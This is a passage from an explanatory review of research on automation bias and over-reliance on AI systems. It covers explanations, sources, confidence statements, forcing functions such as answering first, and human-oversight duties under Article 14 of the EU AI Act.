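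The form of the information matters too. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice in simulated flights. One aid showed only whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and another also gave instructions for what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but pilots given wrong information did worse than pilots with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that something didn't fit. The harm was greater when the aid also gave instructions. Rovira and colleagues found much the same in a study of military command decisions.

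This suggests that designers should show operators the situation and leave the decision to them. But in the spacecraft simulation, Lorenz and colleagues found that people whose aid would act by itself unless they vetoed it spent more time checking its diagnoses than people who had to carry out the repairs themselves. The two groups worked under different time pressure, and practice had strong effects, so the result is hard to interpret. Neither experiment included a display of missing data.

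Each new display also competes with the others for attention. Sheridan and Nadler warn that people learn to ignore alarms when there are too many. They say warnings are probably the least effective way to achieve safety, though perhaps the best way to guard against lawsuits.

### Plainer names and a less human manner

Renaming a machine costs almost nothing and can remove a false impression of what it does, such as the one many drivers get from "Autopilot". A new name mainly affects the beliefs of people who have not yet used the system.

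A language model's manner gives developers more to adjust. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, a review of research on AI tutors by Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), describes work by DeVrio and colleagues that identified 19 kinds of wording that make a machine seem like an agent, including verbs such as "think" and "want". A developer could remove many of them without changing the content of an answer. The review also cites a proposal that designers raise or lower a system's human-likeness to suit the task.

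There is little reason to expect a large gain from making a machine plainer. In an investment experiment, Reani and colleagues found no significant effect of name, picture or writing style on trust. People may also work less well with a plainer machine, since those in Parasuraman and Miller's simulator did better with a polite aid. Designers could keep that aid's good timing and drop the wording that implies understanding.

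### Explanations and sources

Developers often try to help users judge a model's answer by having the model explain it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. It is plausible if people find it coherent, faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer, and useful if it helps people achieve their goals. A plausible explanation that isn't faithful may give users unjustified confidence.

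A language model's explanation of its answer can increase a user's over-trust. A user who reads sensible reasons may conclude that the model reasoned sensibly, although the text may describe a process that never took place. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles that people give language models in decisions, cites findings that explanations lead users to overestimate the models' accuracy. It adds that people may accept wrong predictions if they believe the explanation accurately describes how the model reached them.

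According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. But across five studies with 731 people, they reduced over-reliance when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone, as it does with many equations. An explanation of why a contract is safe to sign may take as long to verify as the contract takes to read, and then most people will read the explanation without checking it.

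In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), giving people sources made them rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones. In Lee and See's terms, sources improved resolution, which a general warning can't do. People also took inconsistencies within an explanation as a cue that the answer might be unreliable. The benefit of sources depends on their quality, so broken links or junk pages presumably wouldn't help.

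Explanations can make people less likely to check an AI system's sources. Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked people without expert knowledge to judge factual claims and an AI system's verdicts on them. Participants could easily open the underlying evidence, and they consistently used it to check the system. They used it less often when the system also gave a written explanation, although they went back to it when the explanation seemed weak or flawed. This habit is reasonable if wrong answers come with bad explanations, but it fails when a wrong answer comes with a good explanation, which language models can easily produce.

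Providing sources mostly leads people to check a model's answers more. A reader who opens the source document no longer has to decide how intelligent the model is, so a mistaken belief about its intelligence does less damage, even if the belief never changes. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study also tried to work out how reliable each source was, although the researchers had deliberately removed the names. They were partly judging whether to trust the document instead of the machine.

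### Statements of uncertainty

Showing how confident a model is in each answer could help users decide which answers to trust. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were poor at judging a model's answers from its explanations, then reworded the explanations to reflect the probability the model assigned to each answer. With the new wording, participants estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

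Users normally see only a model's stated confidence, which tends to be too high on hard questions. Developers should therefore test stated confidence on the kinds of questions users will ask before displaying it. A fixed notice that "AI can make mistakes" avoids false confidence, but it applies equally to every answer, so it can't help users tell reliable answers from unreliable ones.

A stated level of uncertainty also gives users little information about why an answer might be wrong. Sun's thesis includes a method for explaining where a fact-checking system's uncertainty comes from. Unlike a bare "70% sure", a statement such as "two of these reports disagree about the date" would correct a specific belief about what the system knows and show the user where to look.

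These measures help little when the machine's model of the world is wrong and nothing in its data indicates the error. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so it would have had no basis for warning that the reading might be wrong.

### Making people answer first

Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which require people to think before they see the machine's answer or before they can accept it. If a user has written down her own answer, she will at least notice when the machine's answer is different. Many of the people who followed a robot through smoke at Georgia Tech never noticed the exit sign that contradicted it.

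According to *AI Watchdog*, forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations in tasks that consist of a single decision. *Who Does What?* describes versions for language models in which people first read the material, highlight the important parts or form their own view. But in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the designs that most reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found most frustrating or complex.

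Longer tasks are harder to design for, because people don't want to write a report before reading the machine's draft. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested asking questions about the machine's plan instead. In the summer of 2025, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

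Everyone first judged whether the work was ready to use. One group then had to pick out the assumptions behind each step of the plan, and another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither. Everyone then judged the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the errors.

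The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and the "what if" group accepted it most often. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. In their pairwise tests, however, over-reliance differed significantly only between those two groups. Neither differed significantly from the group that had no questions, so the tests don't show that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing. The result is still evidence against adding a question just because it sounds thoughtful. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so their ratings were a poor guide to which questions reduced over-reliance.

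Forcing functions increase checking but mostly don't change what people believe about the machine. In the study by Colombatto and colleagues, people who had answered first still switched to ChatGPT's answer in most disagreements. The study had no comparison group, so answering first may have prevented even more switching. But a user who firmly believes that the machine's judgment is better than hers can write down her answer, notice the conflict and defer anyway, as Sheridan described. Asking people what a plan assumes comes closer to correcting the belief, because it directs them to assumptions that the machine may not have had the information to check.

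Answering first may also preserve the skill operators need to check the machine. Qadir and Mumtaz describe a study in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice, but 17% worse in an exam without it than students who had never used it. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people retained knowledge only when they actively considered a recommendation before accepting it. An operator whose own accuracy declines becomes less able to recognise the machine's errors, even if she has a modest view of its intelligence.

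### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns some of this research into a legal duty for companies that supply high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The company must also supply the system in a form that lets them remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

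These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and delayed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery and medical devices.

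Making operators aware of automation bias is the weakest of these protections if a company only warns them about it. Bahner and colleagues warned all their participants, and 80% of those who received only the warning missed the first fault that the aid failed to announce. The duty to make a system's limits understandable is more promising, because it concerns what the particular machine can and can't do. A company could meet this duty with a manual that operators don't read, or with a screen that shows which information the system lacked for the current case.

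For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally also requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made about as many errors with an automated aid as people working alone. But those crews worked side by side and could leave the checking to each other. Separate verification should work better, as long as the second person doesn't know what the first decided and has evidence besides the system's output.
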